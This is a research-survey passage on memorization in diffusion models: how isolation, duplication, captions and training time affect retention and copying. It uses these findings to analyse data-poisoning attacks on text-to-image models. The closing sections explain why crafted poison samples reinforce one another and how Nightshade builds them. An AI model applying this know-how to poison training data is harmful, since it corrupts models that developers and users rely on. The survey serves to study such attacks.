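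The retention test in this experiment used a single denoising step, so it shows only that the network barely moves the image in one step, which is weaker evidence than a basin that survives many steps. López Amado and colleagues also chose the tolerance after trying several, because their original choice barely separated most of the groups. The comparison between the two networks makes the result more convincing, since it applies the same tolerance to the same image and changes only whether the network trained on that image.

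### Why a retained image seldom appears

With the exact denoiser, an image's distance from the others doesn't make it more likely to be generated. The sampler reverses the process that added noise, so samples that start from pure noise reproduce the training data in their original proportions. An image that makes up one part in N of the data therefore appears once in N samples on average. In the one-dimensional example, the paths from noise to image can't cross, so with nine clean images, only the highest tenth of starting values lead to the outlier. With 99,999 clean images, only the highest hundred-thousandth do, which requires a random draw more than four standard deviations above the average. The outlier's critical scale falls only from 3.0 to 1.8 as the number of clean images rises from nine to 99,999.

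In *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry and Cyclic Denoising*, Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure that adds some noise to an image, denoises it completely and repeats the cycle. They proved that the effect of isolation depends on the amount of noise. With little noise, an image that starts near an isolated training image returns to it with high probability, and the guarantee is stronger the farther that training image is from the others. As the noise grows without limit, the procedure becomes equally likely to produce any training image, however isolated.

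Trained networks can generate an image more or less often than this rule predicts. The planted-outlier networks did so less often. Each trained on 11,512 examples, so the exact denoiser would generate a single-copy image about 9 times in 100,000 samples and an image with eight copies about 69 times. The networks generated images with up to four copies at most 0.25 times on average, and images with eight copies between 1.3 and 13.6 times. The outliers' small share of the training data therefore can't fully explain why they failed to appear.

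In another experiment, López Amado and colleagues repeated 64 CIFAR-10 photographs between 2 and 800 times each. The repeats made up about 20 percent of the training data, but 33 percent of the generated samples were copies of them. That network had trained for much longer, so the two experiments aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a network can underrepresent what is rare and overrepresent what is frequent. Retention of the repeated photographs hardly depended on the number of copies. Eight copies raised the typical critical scale from 0.14 to 1.04, and 800 copies raised it only to 1.43.

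The outliers may be missing partly because generation seldom reaches the noisy images from which the network learned to recover them. Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models*, point out that the noisy versions of a training image all lie at nearly the same distance from it, in a thin shell. Except at high noise, the shells of different images don't overlap, so each training step teaches the network to recover the image at the centre of one shell. They found that sampling from pure noise leaves these shells after a few steps, after which the network must extrapolate. In tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, larger networks came closer to the exact denoiser inside the shells but moved further from it outside.

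Song and colleagues added noise to training images and had a large network denoise them, instead of starting from pure noise. The network returned the original image even when they had added a lot of noise. A good denoiser also recovers much of a photograph it has never seen, so this is weaker evidence of memorization than it looks. When López Amado and colleagues trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, they found no difference in critical scale between training images and unseen ones.

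Verma, Dileep and colleagues used their noising cycles to look for basins that ordinary sampling misses. In a network trained on 4,096 portraits of celebrities, 0.1 percent of ordinary samples were copies, compared with more than 30 percent after 500 cycles. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, one run started from a generated picture that looked nothing like the training image for its prompt and reached that image after 70 cycles. But early in training on CIFAR-10, about half of the runs settled on stripes, nearly uniform colours or other patterns that matched no training image. By late in training, almost none did.

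The gap between retention and generation also appears in large text-to-image models. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) ranked training images by their average distance to their 1,000 nearest neighbours in CLIP's features and tried to extract the most isolated ones. Google's Imagen reproduced 3 of the top 500, and each of those 3 occurred only once in its training data. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of the top 10,000. Carlini and colleagues attribute the difference to Imagen's greater capacity, longer training and smaller dataset. They also trained 16 small models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and tested how easily an outsider could tell whether a model had trained on a given image. The easiest images to detect all looked very different from the rest of the dataset.

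Isolation can explain why a poisoned model keeps a trace of one mislabelled cat, but not why most of its pictures for "dog" show cats. In the exact denoiser, the cat's effect on the output is limited to its share of the training data, however far it lies from the dogs. The cat's basin also exists only below the critical scale, so it probably affects denoising too late to change a picture's subject.

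Experiments by Dodson and colleagues confirm that influence at low noise isn't enough. They generated images with one of their two CIFAR-10 networks at most noise levels and the other at the rest. When they used the copying network, which was trained on 1,000 images, only at noise levels between 0.14 and 8.4, the copy rate rose from 0 to 92 percent. Using it only below 0.14, or only above 8.4, produced no copies.

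### How far trained networks depart from the theory

López Amado and colleagues compared the critical scales of 1,047 training images in trained networks with those in the exact denoiser for the same data. The exact denoiser's value was always higher, so it works as an upper limit. Most networks fell far below it. Images that a network hadn't memorized typically reached 1 to 6 percent of the limit, and memorized ones about 20 to 60 percent.

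The theory also fails to predict how retention changes with dataset size. The formula predicts that the critical scale falls by a factor of about 1.5 as the training set grows from 100 to 50,000 images. In trained networks it fell by a factor of 83. All the networks were trained for the same number of steps, so the one with 100 images was trained on each image far more often.

The planted outliers raise a more basic problem with the distance argument. The table shows the median critical scale for three groups of added images.

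| Added images | Exact denoiser | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, one copy | 7.28 | 0.45 |
| Coloured digits, one copy | 6.85 | 1.46 |
| Coloured digits, 32 copies | 10.30 | 4.02 |

The exact denoiser retains single-copy digits slightly less strongly than single-copy photographs, but the trained networks retain the digits about three times as strongly as the photographs. The digits' pixel-by-pixel distance from the photographs, which is the only distance in the theorem, doesn't explain this difference. Within each source, images farther from the training data gained more from being in the training set, but the correlation was modest, at 0.33.

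One possible explanation, which Merger and Goldt mention, is that networks may in effect compare images in their own representation, where distances differ from those between pixels. An outlier would then be an image that is unusual in terms of what the network has learned. This would fit the digits, since what a network learns from denoising photographs is of little help with a handwritten 7. But it makes the theory harder to apply, because calculating an image's critical scale would require knowing that representation as well as the dataset.

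A model with too little capacity for its dataset may never form a basin around an outlier, even though the exact denoiser would. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* that a network too small to store every training image will memorize only if storing some of them gives a lower training error than learning the general pattern. In experiments with artificial data, comparing these two errors accurately predicted the model size at which copying took over.

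The pull of isolated images also depends on training time. Verma, Dileep and colleagues trained a network on 1,024 portraits and found the first signs of basins around training images after 65,000 steps and the first copies after 90,000. Both took longer to appear with larger datasets, roughly in proportion to the number of images. On a web-scale dataset, training may end before most single images have basins of their own. Whether isolated images get basins first is also disputed. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that networks copy images with common features earlier in training than images with rare ones.

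## How captions turn a large dataset into many small ones

In a dataset of a million images without captions, the exact denoiser would generate any single outlier about once in a million samples. Captions raise this rate because the exact denoiser for a caption uses only the training images that have it. If only 100 of the million images have a certain caption, the denoiser generates each of them about once in a hundred samples for that caption, or 10,000 times as often. The outlier's critical scale rises much less, from about 0.17 to 0.24 times its distance from the other images if that distance stays the same. Captions therefore mainly affect how often a model generates an image, which the image's isolation alone could not explain.

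### The average for one caption

Baptista and colleagues derive the conditional optimum, which is the exact denoiser's formula with both sums restricted to the training images that share the caption. An image with a different caption gets no weight, even if it is the closest one in the whole dataset.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, 99,999 clean images lie at 0, one outlier lies at 10, and the current noisy image is at 8. Without captions, the estimate at σ = 2 is 0.2. If only nine of the images at 0 share the outlier's caption, the estimate for that caption is 9.95, because the other 99,990 no longer count.

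The formula treats "a dog in the park" and "a dog in a park" as unrelated captions, and few training captions may exactly match the short prompts Shan and colleagues used to measure attack success. The conditional optimum therefore can't predict what a poisoned model draws for a word.

### Labels without information

Labels can cause copying even if they contain no information about the images. Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, trained networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with randomly assigned labels. They counted copies by the same rule as Dodson and colleagues. When all the photographs had the same label, about 10 percent of the generated images were copies. With 1,000 different labels, about five photographs each, the rate was over 90 percent. Random labels led to about as much copying as the true classes did, so labels apparently cause copying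 by dividing the photographs into groups, regardless of what they reveal about the images.

In the most extreme test, each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs had its own label, and more than 65 percent of the generated images were copies. The same kind of network produced no copies when trained without labels.

The labels still didn't create fully separate datasets. Networks without labels reached a copy rate of 90 percent on about 1,000 photographs, so adding 1,000 labels to 5,000 photographs had roughly the same effect as shrinking the dataset to 1,000 photographs, not to five. If each unique label had created a dataset of one image, the copy rate in the last test should have approached 100 percent, although longer training might have raised the measured rate further.

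Some of the increase may also come from labels making it easier to generate images that the network would have memorized anyway. A unique label lets the sampler target one particular photograph. Without labels, a network could memorize the same photograph but almost never generate it. Gu and colleagues give a similar explanation, but they counted only generated copies, so they can't separate this effect from an increase in memorization.

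They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. In one version, every photograph had the caption "a picture". In the other, the caption also named the class. The table shows the percentage of generated images that were copies when all the denoiser's weights were updated.

| Training photographs | Same caption for all | Caption names the class |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 21.95 | 46.89 |
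| 800 | 7.30 | 20.46 |
| 1,000 | 2.85 | 10.67 |
| 2,000 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

Captions that named the class increased copying at every dataset size, but the number of photographs per caption doesn't explain the whole pattern. With 2,000 photographs split among ten captions, or about 200 each, the copy rate is 0.21 percent. With 400 photographs under one caption, it is about 22 percent, even though that caption covers twice as many photographs. The photographs under other captions evidently reduce copying too, unless the difference comes from how often the network trained on each photograph.

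LoRA, which fine-tunes only a small set of added weights, reduced copying sharply. At the smallest of three settings, the model produced no copies with either kind of caption. A narrow caption therefore leads to copying only if training can change the network enough to store the images.

### Detailed and vague conditions

Real captions, unlike random labels, describe their images. In *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features*, Kim and Lee (2026) studied models that are trained with a different condition for each image and then given conditions that never occurred in training. They consider this setup approximately the same as text-to-image generation.

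The first set of experiments used networks of four widths, trained on 32,768 small grayscale portraits from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. The condition was the portrait reduced to a grid of 8×8, 4×4 or 2×2 values. With finer grids, copying began in narrower networks. With the 2×2 grid, even the widest network copied only 4.5 percent of the time when given conditions from its training data. A second set of experiments used noisy portraits as conditions, and again more informative conditions led to copying in narrower networks.

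For new conditions, less than 0.2 percent of the samples were copies in every setting except the widest network with the 2×2 grid, where 1.9 percent were. But the samples for a single new 8×8 condition were nearly identical. Kim and Lee call this "malign generalization," in which the network produces a suitable new face but loses the variety that the condition should allow.

This happens because each training condition has only one correct image, whatever noise the training program adds, so a network can reduce its error by relying less on the noisy image and more on the condition. For a simplified network whose first layer stays fixed, Kim and Lee showed that the variety in its outputs disappears as the network's width approaches infinity. The average output for a new condition becomes as accurate as a linear regression from conditions to images.

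The 2×2 grids caused little copying even though each belonged to one portrait, whereas Gu's unique labels caused a lot, probably because a network can easily tell separate labels apart but many of the grids are nearly the same. Captions probably fall between these extremes. A long, unusual caption may lead to one training image, while the vectors for "a photo of a dog" lie close to those of many other captions. A model could then copy an image when prompted with its full caption but still draw varied dogs when prompted with only the word "dog".

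These experiments can't show how strong that effect is with text. The networks received the condition as an extra image channel instead of through cross-attention, and the theory excludes duplicate images and repeated captions, both of which are common in web data.

### Conditions act at high noise

An isolated image's basin usually affects denoising too late to change a picture's subject. Conditioning could partly remove this limit. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, measured how much better a network denoises its training images than unseen ones at each noise level. Their relative generalization gap is

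G(σ) = (L_unseen(σ) − L_train(σ)) / L_train(σ)

where the two L terms are the average squared errors on unseen images and training images. A gap of 0.1 means that the error on unseen images is 10 percent higher.

Kaiser and Kollmann automatically sorted the CIFAR-10 photographs into classes of visually similar images, varied the number of classes, and trained a separate network with each set of labels. With more classes, the gap widened and moved to higher noise levels. At low noise, the number of classes made no difference. They conclude that the condition mainly guides the early part of generation, which is also when the layout forms.

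The gap shows only that narrower conditions make a network depend more on its particular training images at noise levels where a few images could change the subject of a picture. It does not show that they do change the subject, and it does not measure copying. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a simplified class of models, the training error can fall to zero without the models reproducing their training images.

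The effect was also weaker in the networks than in a simple mathematical model where the training images were points on a circle and the predictions for one class were independent of the other classes. Kaiser and Kollmann think this is because a single network's predictions for different classes aren't independent.

### When generation settles on one image

Dataset size affects when, during generation, the outcome narrows to a single training image. Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, found two transitions in models that follow the exact denoiser. The noisy image first settles into one of the main classes, such as pandas or seashores, which they call speciation. It is then drawn to one training image and ends there, which they call collapse.

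To understand collapse, we can picture a ball around each training image that contains its typical noisy versions. At high noise, the balls overlap and together cover the region where noisy versions of new images would lie. The exact denoiser then behaves almost like one computed from the whole distribution the images came from. As the noise falls, the balls shrink until they no longer cover that region. Each noisy image then belongs to one ball, and the denoiser returns it to the training image at the centre. With fewer training images, this collapse happens at a higher noise level.

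For data that form Gaussian clouds, Biroli and colleagues obtain an explicit formula. Converted to the noise level σ, it is

σ_collapse = s / √(n^(2/m) − 1)

where n is the number of training images, m is the number of values in each image and s is the spread of those values within a cloud. For small colour images with m = 3,072, collapse occurs at the following noise levels.

| Training images | Noise level at collapse |
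|---|---|
| 600 million | 8.7 s |
| 50,000 | 11.9 s |
| 100 | 18.2 s |
| 5 | 31 s |
| 1 | no upper limit |

The last row agrees with the conditional optimum. If a caption has only one image, the optimum returns that image at any noise level. The values in the other rows change slowly with n because they depend on it almost entirely through its logarithm, and the critical scale depends on the image's share in the same way.

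Applying the formula to one caption would mean replacing n with the number of images that have that caption. But s would also change, because those images usually resemble one another more than images in general do. If s were half as large, 100 images would collapse at 9.1 times the original spread, almost the same level as 600 million unrestricted images. Having few images therefore makes collapse happen much earlier in generation only if those images are still varied.

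The formula also assumes that the network has learned the exact denoiser. Biroli and colleagues tested the theory on real images, using a criterion that doesn't require Gaussian data. They stopped generation at different points, made two copies of the noisy image, and continued each with different random noise. If both ended at the same training image, collapse had already occurred. The results matched the predictions well, but the training sets contained only 200 or 2,000 images. With larger sets, the networks couldn't reproduce the exact denoiser at low noise.

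### How long training takes to produce copies

A network can learn to generate good images long before it starts to copy its training images. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 CelebA portraits. Image quality peaked after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of portraits. Copying began after about 300 steps for each portrait in the dataset. With 1,000 portraits, the network therefore generated good images without copying for about 200,000 steps. By these figures, that interval disappears at around 330 portraits.

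Networks memorize small datasets sooner, and not only because they train on each image more often. Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole dataset in every step, so that after a given number of steps every network had trained on each image equally often. The time before copying still grew in proportion to the size of the dataset. They attribute the delay to the exact denoiser, whose output at low noise changes abruptly between training images. Networks learn smooth functions before abrupt ones.

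Above a certain dataset size, which depends on the network, a diffusion model doesn't copy its training data, however long it trains. Researchers have proposed limited capacity, the training procedure and the network's structure as reasons why diffusion models generalize. Marion and Wu (2026) point out in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that it is still unclear how these factors interact.

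Having few images of a concept isn't enough to predict early copying, because the model also trains on those images less often. Suppose that 500 images in a dataset of a million show the concept. By the rule of 300 steps per image, a model trained only on those 500 would take 150,000 steps to memorize them. In the full dataset, only one image in 2,000 shows the concept, so the same amount of training on it takes 300 million steps, which is also what the rule gives for the full million. On this calculation, dividing a dataset by caption wouldn't make copying start any sooner. Gu's experiments suggest that it does, since labelled networks copied far more than unlabelled ones after comparable training, so the calculation must leave something out.

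### What other concepts contribute

Both results on dataset size come from networks trained without captions, so applying either to one concept inside a large dataset is an inference. That inference is uncertain because different concepts share the network's weights. A network that learned fur, legs and grass from a million other images doesn't have to learn them again from 500 pictures of a rare dog breed.

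Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the closest direct test in *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics*, which examined when one shared model learns and memorizes each of its classes. They analysed a simplified network mathematically, then trained ordinary denoising networks on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The classes followed different schedules, so a model can memorize some while it still draws others badly. These schedules depended more on how much the images within a class varied than on the class's share of the data, although a strong imbalance could reverse the order.

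The same analysis shows that a very rare class becomes distinguishable only at a lower noise level, and therefore later in generation. That level is roughly proportional to the square root of the class's share of the data, so a class a hundred times rarer emerges at about a tenth of the noise. These models had no labels, so they had to infer the class from the noisy image. A caption supplies that information from the start, which may be why narrower conditions took effect at high noise in Kaiser and Kollmann's experiment.

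In models that do receive labels, images of common classes don't fully make up for a shortage of images of rare ones. *Class-Balancing Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that image quality drops for rare classes when the training data are unbalanced. *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* (2025) finds that generated images of rare classes also become less varied. Its method trains the network to make nearly the same estimates at high noise with and without the label, so that rare classes benefit from what the network has learned about common ones. Combined with a second change to the training objective, this increased the variety. A rare class in ordinary training therefore behaves partly like a small dataset, but how much it benefits from other classes depends on the training method.

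None of these experiments used poisoned data, and most measured copying or variety rather than a change in what the images depicted. A model can also learn from a small set without copying any particular image. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes two networks trained on separate sets of 2,048 CelebA portraits. Given the same starting noise, they generated nearly identical faces until memorization began. Until then, the output depended on what the portraits had in common, and hardly at all on which ones each network had trained on.

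## The view that typical images are learned first and outliers last

A network starts to copy some of its training images before others. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues argue that images made of common parts appear first and unusual ones last. If isolated images came first instead, a rare picture could affect a model's output early in training.

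### Three hypotheses about the order

One hypothesis is that after a network learns the general pattern, the first images it memorizes are outliers. The images it still denoises badly at that point are mostly unusual ones, so they account for most of the remaining error and cause most of the changes to the weights. Classifiers also learn the general rule first and fit atypical or mislabelled examples afterwards.

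For diffusion models, the hypothesis rests on an analogy. *Memorization to Generalization* (Pham, Raya and colleagues, 2025) compares generation to recall from an associative memory, a network that stores patterns as low points in an energy landscape. As in the exact denoiser, close neighbours can merge. In the memory, they form a single low point that matches neither, while an isolated pattern keeps its own. When Pham and colleagues trained networks on larger and larger datasets, they found low points that matched no training image just as the networks shifted from copying to generating new images. One network repeatedly generated the same one-sleeved shirt, although the shirts in its training data had two sleeves or none. These experiments varied the size of the dataset but not how isolated particular images were.

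Another hypothesis is that networks learn images with common features first. Networks reproduce duplicated images sooner, probably because each duplicate pushes the weights in the same direction. A feature that recurs in thousands of different images might also push the weights in a consistent direction, and an image made entirely of such features would then need little further training.

Rarity may also make no difference. Bonnaire and colleagues found a rule of 300 training steps per image, which gives a single time for the whole dataset rather than one for each image. Some images are easier to copy than others, though. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 diffusion models copied 1,280 training images, and a GAN, an older type of image generator, copied 361. The two sets shared 244 images, while chance would have produced an overlap of about 10. The overlap doesn't show what those images have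 in common.

### Strings with known parts

Nobody can list all the parts of a photograph, so Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues used strings of symbols that follow a fixed hierarchy of rules. Each string starts as one of six root symbols. Rules replace each symbol with two new ones, and after four rounds the string has 16 symbols. Each replacement can use any of four rules, and a string takes 15 replacements, so there are 6.4 billion valid strings. The training set contained 20,000 distinct strings.

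To make some strings rarer than others, they gave the four rules at one level of the hierarchy unequal probabilities, proportional to 1, 1/2^α, 1/3^α and 1/4^α. At α = 1, the probabilities are 48, 24, 16 and 12 percent. The likelihood of a string is the product of the probabilities of its rules, so a string made of common parts can count as common even though it occurs only once in the data.

The networks had no captions, and the noise replaced symbols at random instead of adding Gaussian noise. At each checkpoint, the researchers generated 100,000 strings and recorded which training strings appeared for the first time. More likely strings appeared earlier on average, and the average time fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the likelihood. This held for networks with 25 million and 409 million parameters.

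Neither duplicates nor chance can explain the result. There were no duplicates, and with unequal rules at the bottom level and α = 1, a generator that followed the rules perfectly and had memorized nothing would produce only about three training strings in every 100,000.

The networks also copied parts before whole strings. Some eight-symbol halves will match the training data even without copying, so Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues corrected for this. If the training data contain a share f of all valid halves for a given rule, and a share g of the generated halves match them, the excess is

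λ = (g − f) / (1 − f)

With f = 0.2 and g = 0.6, λ is 0.5, as if the network copied half the time and followed the rules the rest of the time. In the experiment, λ rose before complete copies became detectable, and it rose fastest for halves built with the most frequent rule.

The exception was when the unequal rules were at the top of the hierarchy. More probable strings did not appear earlier in that case, perhaps because each string involves only one choice at the top. At α = 1, the most probable strings are only four times as probable as the least probable ones with the unequal rules there, compared with about 65,000 times with them at the bottom. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues also suggest that the networks never form a representation of the root symbol. Either way, the exception weakens the case for applying this view to rare concepts, since a concept that few images show seems closer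 to a rare choice at the top than to a rare detail.

### Datasets with more rare strings

If rare strings take longer to memorize, a dataset with many of them should take longer on average. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues confirmed this by varying α. At α = 2, the most frequent of the four rules has a probability of 70 percent, so a few patterns dominate the data. Smaller values of α spread the data more evenly over the rules, and the networks took longer to reproduce the training strings.

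They also moved the unequal rules from one level to another while keeping α at 2. All the networks learned to produce valid strings at about the same time, but copying began later when the rare choices were classes, at the top level, than when they were details, at the bottom. They suspect this is partly because a string has eight places for a bottom-level rule and only one for a top-level rule, so the network gets eight times as many examples of a rare detail. The difference was smaller at α = 1, and larger networks passed through it faster.

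Slow learning of rare strings can't be the whole explanation, because the delay was longest at the level where rare strings did not appear later than common ones. Moving the unequal rules also changes how varied the data are, and that difference alone might account for the delay. With unequal rules at the top, the other 14 choices in each string remain fully varied, compared with only seven when the unequal rules are at the bottom. Measured by entropy, the data with unequal rules at the top are about 32 times as varied.

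### Portraits and the overproduction of common features

To test the idea on photographs, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues used CelebA portraits, which are labelled for 40 attributes such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick". They estimated each portrait's likelihood from 38 of these using an Ising model, which accounts for how common each attribute is and which ones tend to occur together. They left out necklaces, which cropping often removed, and slightly open mouths, which had unreliable labels.

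A network trained on 10,000 portraits generated 50,000 images at each checkpoint, and the share that were copies of training portraits reached 29.2 percent. Portraits with more likely attributes were copied earlier on average. A network trained on 1,000 portraits reached 98 percent and showed a similar trend, though with a slight uptick instead of a straight line. A portrait that is never copied has no memorization time, so the averages presumably leave out the slowest cases.

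Around the time copying began, the networks overproduced common features, which Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues call "slop". When the networks generated strings, the mix of rules in their output first approached the mix in the training data and then moved away from it. They overused the most frequent rule and underused the rarer ones, while the share of valid strings temporarily fell. The researchers think the networks were storing individual strings in capacity that had supported the rarer rules.

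For the portraits, the average likelihood of the generated images rose after image quality had levelled off but before copying was widespread. This phase lasted longer in a network with 63 million parameters than in one with 109 million. The evidence is less direct than for the strings because a classifier labelled the generated portraits. Its accuracy averaged 90.6 percent but was as low as 70.5 percent for some attributes. If the classifier tends to assign common attributes to unclear pictures, it would exaggerate the effect. This could have affected the smaller network's result, because its image quality got worse during this phase.

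If a model overproduces common features, a minority of poison samples would be less able to dominate a concept's output. If cats make up 18 percent of the images captioned "dog", they should appear in less than 18 percent of the output, but Shan and colleagues measured a failure rate of 77 percent in a comparable case. Overproduction could help the attacker only if the cats shared more features with one another than the dogs did.

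### Extracting outliers from large models

In the outlier test in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Imagen reproduced 3 of the 500 most isolated images and Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. The Imagen result seems to support the opposite view, but Carlini and colleagues didn't include ordinary images for comparison.

The other images they tried to extract were heavily duplicated. Imagen reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images, or 2.3 percent, compared with 0.6 percent of the outliers. Stable Diffusion closely reproduced 94 of the 350,000 most duplicated images, or about 2.7 in 10,000. At that rate, a test of 10,000 images would extract none about one time in 15. Failing to extract any outliers from Stable Diffusion is therefore only weak evidence that outliers are harder to extract than duplicated images, and it doesn't show how they compare with typical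 images that occur once.

The case for outliers is stronger if we look at retention. In tests on CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues identified 71 percent of the training images from the denoising error, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Yet about a million samples from similar models contained copies of only 2.5 percent of the training images. Carlini and colleagues also added images of random noise to a training set, and some of these reached the highest possible retention score after being inserted only twice.

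Results for duplicated images depend heavily on the test. Duplicates were the easiest images to extract from the large models, but in CIFAR-10 they were the hardest to detect. The detection test is meant to determine whether a particular image was in the training data, which is almost impossible if an identical image may have been there instead.

### How both results can be true

When a training image first appears among a network's samples depends on how often the network generates it, as well as on when the network stored it. In a sample of 50,000, a copy is likely to appear only if the network generates that image at least about once in 50,000 attempts. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* that networks that copy heavily reproduce every training image, but at different frequencies. An image that appears late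 may therefore have been stored much earlier. In Verma, Dileep and colleagues' experiment on 1,024 portraits, copies exceeded 1 percent of the samples only at step 155,000, 90,000 steps after the first signs of basins.

Both sides have used the CelebA portraits. Merger and Goldt found that networks copied portraits with hats more than portraits without hats, which they attribute to the greater variety among the portraits with hats. Hats are uncommon in CelebA, so the estimate from attributes would usually give these portraits a lower likelihood and predict that they appear later.

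The findings are compatible because Merger and Goldt's copy rates don't measure how often a network generates an image. Suppose two samples land nearest to an isolated portrait and both are copies, while 200 land nearest to a typical portrait and 20 are copies. The copy rate is 100 percent for the isolated portrait and 10 percent for the typical one, but the network generates the typical portrait ten times as often, so it will probably appear first.

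The studies also disagree about what makes an image rare.

| Study | Meaning of "rare" | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues | Unlikely parts or attributes | First appearance in generated samples | Common images appeared earlier |
| Merger and Goldt | Far from the 10 nearest neighbours | Share of nearby samples that are copies | Higher for isolated images |
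| Carlini and colleagues | Far from the 1,000 nearest neighbours | Whether a large model can generate a copy | Some outliers extracted, but no typical images tested |
| López Amado and colleagues | From a different source than the rest | Retention and generated copies | Unusual images retained with fewer copies, but not generated sooner |

Distance and likelihood often agree, since an image made of common parts probably has close neighbours. But a portrait of a smiling young woman can have very common attributes and still be far from other images because of an odd pose or background.

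The two definitions differ most clearly on poisoned images. An ordinary picture of a cat has common parts and many neighbours in a web dataset, so by either definition it is typical of the dataset as a whole. The caption "dog" makes it unusual. Among images captioned "dog", it is far from the others, although its fur, ears and grass are common there too. The experiments with strings and portraits had no captions, so they can't show whether a network would learn this pairing early or late.

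### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would separately vary an image's distance, its number of copies and the size of its concept in a model trained with captions. One possible design starts with 180 concepts that each have at least 10,000 images, then randomly assigns 60 concepts to keep 100 images each, 60 to keep 1,000 and 60 to keep 10,000. Random assignment would help separate the effect of concept size from the other ways rare and common concepts usually differ.

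They would then add one foreign image to each concept, with a caption that names the concept. In latent features, the image would be close to the concept's other images, moderately far from them or very far from them. It would occur 1, 4, 16 or 64 times. This gives 36 combinations, with five concepts each. At each distance, some images should have common parts and others rare ones, to separate the two definitions of rarity. With only one foreign image per concept, the added images would be unlikely to reinforce one another. The whole dataset would contain about 670,000 image-caption pairs, fewer than the million on which Shan and colleagues trained a model in eight days.

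A second network would train on the same concepts with different foreign images. For each added image x, the researchers could then measure retention at every checkpoint as

R(x) = L_without(x) − L_with(x)

where L is the average denoising error of the network that trained without or with the image. Sule and colleagues use essentially this difference. Under several assumptions, they prove an upper limit on its size that grows with the distance to the nearest training image. An isolated image can therefore have a large effect on the network, but the proof doesn't show that it must.

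The critical scale, measured with and without the caption, would provide another measure of retention. Comparing the two values would show whether the network has tied the foreign image to the concept or only stored the picture. López Amado and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.4 retained one memorized image without any caption but lost it when given the wrong caption.

To test what each network generates, the researchers would prompt it with the image's full caption and with a short prompt such as "a photo of a dog". They would count copies and, separately, pictures that no longer show the concept. With 3,000 samples per prompt, they would have a 95 percent chance of finding a copy that the network generates once in a thousand attempts.

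If isolation mainly affects retention, R should rise earlier for distant images, even those with one copy, while the number of generated copies should depend mostly on the image's share of its concept. If networks learn typical images first, R should rise earlier for images that are close or have common parts. Distant images could also be retained early but generated late, in which case each side would be right about what it measured. For poisoning, the result from the short prompt would matter most. If one distant image with few copies could replace most of the pictures for a large concept, isolation alone would explain a successful attack, but no experiment has shown this so far.

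## The view that crafted examples win because they agree with one another

Successful attacks use dozens or hundreds of poison samples, which can reinforce one another. Shan and colleagues argue that natural images of a concept vary so much that their effects on the model partly cancel, while an attacker can craft samples that all change the model in the same direction. Together with concept sparsity, this would explain why about 100 optimized samples can have the same effect as 500 to 1,000 ordinary mislabelled ones.

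### When training updates cancel

We can picture each image-caption pair's update to the network as an arrow in a space with one dimension per weight. Photographs with "dog" in the caption might show a puppy on a sofa, a sled team or a greyhound in a crowd. Their arrows all point slightly towards drawing dogs but otherwise point in mostly different directions, so much of their effect cancels when training adds them up.

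If n arrows each have length 1 and the average cosine similarity between two of them is r, their sum has length

√(n + n(n − 1)r)

The sum has length n when all the arrows point the same way (r = 1), but only √n when they are unrelated (r = 0). The table compares small sets of arrows that point in similar directions with a set of 2,260, the average number of clean samples per concept for the model that Shan and colleagues trained from scratch.

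| Number of updates | Average similarity r | Length of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 |
| 2,260 | 0 | 48 |
| 2,260 | 0.01 | 231 |
| 2,260 | 0.05 | 507 |

If all updates are the same size, 50 that agree perfectly have a slightly longer sum than 2,260 that have nothing in common. But the updates from clean pictures of dogs must have something in common, or the model could never learn the word "dog". If their similarity is just 0.01, their sum is more than four times as long as that of the 50. Cancellation among the clean updates could therefore let 500 crafted samples compete with the clean data, but 50 would need some further advantage. For example, their updates might be larger, because an image that contradicts what the model has learned produces a larger error.

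These similarities are only illustrations. Shan and colleagues don't report how much the updates from clean or poison samples agree, so the central claim of their explanation is an inference from the success rates.

### How Nightshade makes samples agree

The Nightshade method reduces variation in the captions, the choice of replacement and the images. Its captions are almost entirely about the targeted concept, such as a dog, which concentrates the update on the word "dog". A caption such as "my sister and her dog at the lake" would spread the update over several words.

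All the poison samples for a concept also use the same replacement. If half the poison for "dog" showed cats and the other half showed teapots, the two halves would partly work against each other. Even photographs of cats vary in pose, background and lighting, so Nightshade takes its anchor images from a text-to-image model prompted for a plain picture of a cat. These pictures contain little besides the cat and show the kind of cat the model already tends to generate.

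These generated cats would already work as dirty-label poison. The clean-label step hides the poison by moving the latent features of real dog photographs towards those of the anchors. It isn't meant to strengthen the poison, and it may make the examples agree less with one another, because the limit on visible change can leave some of each photograph's original features in place.

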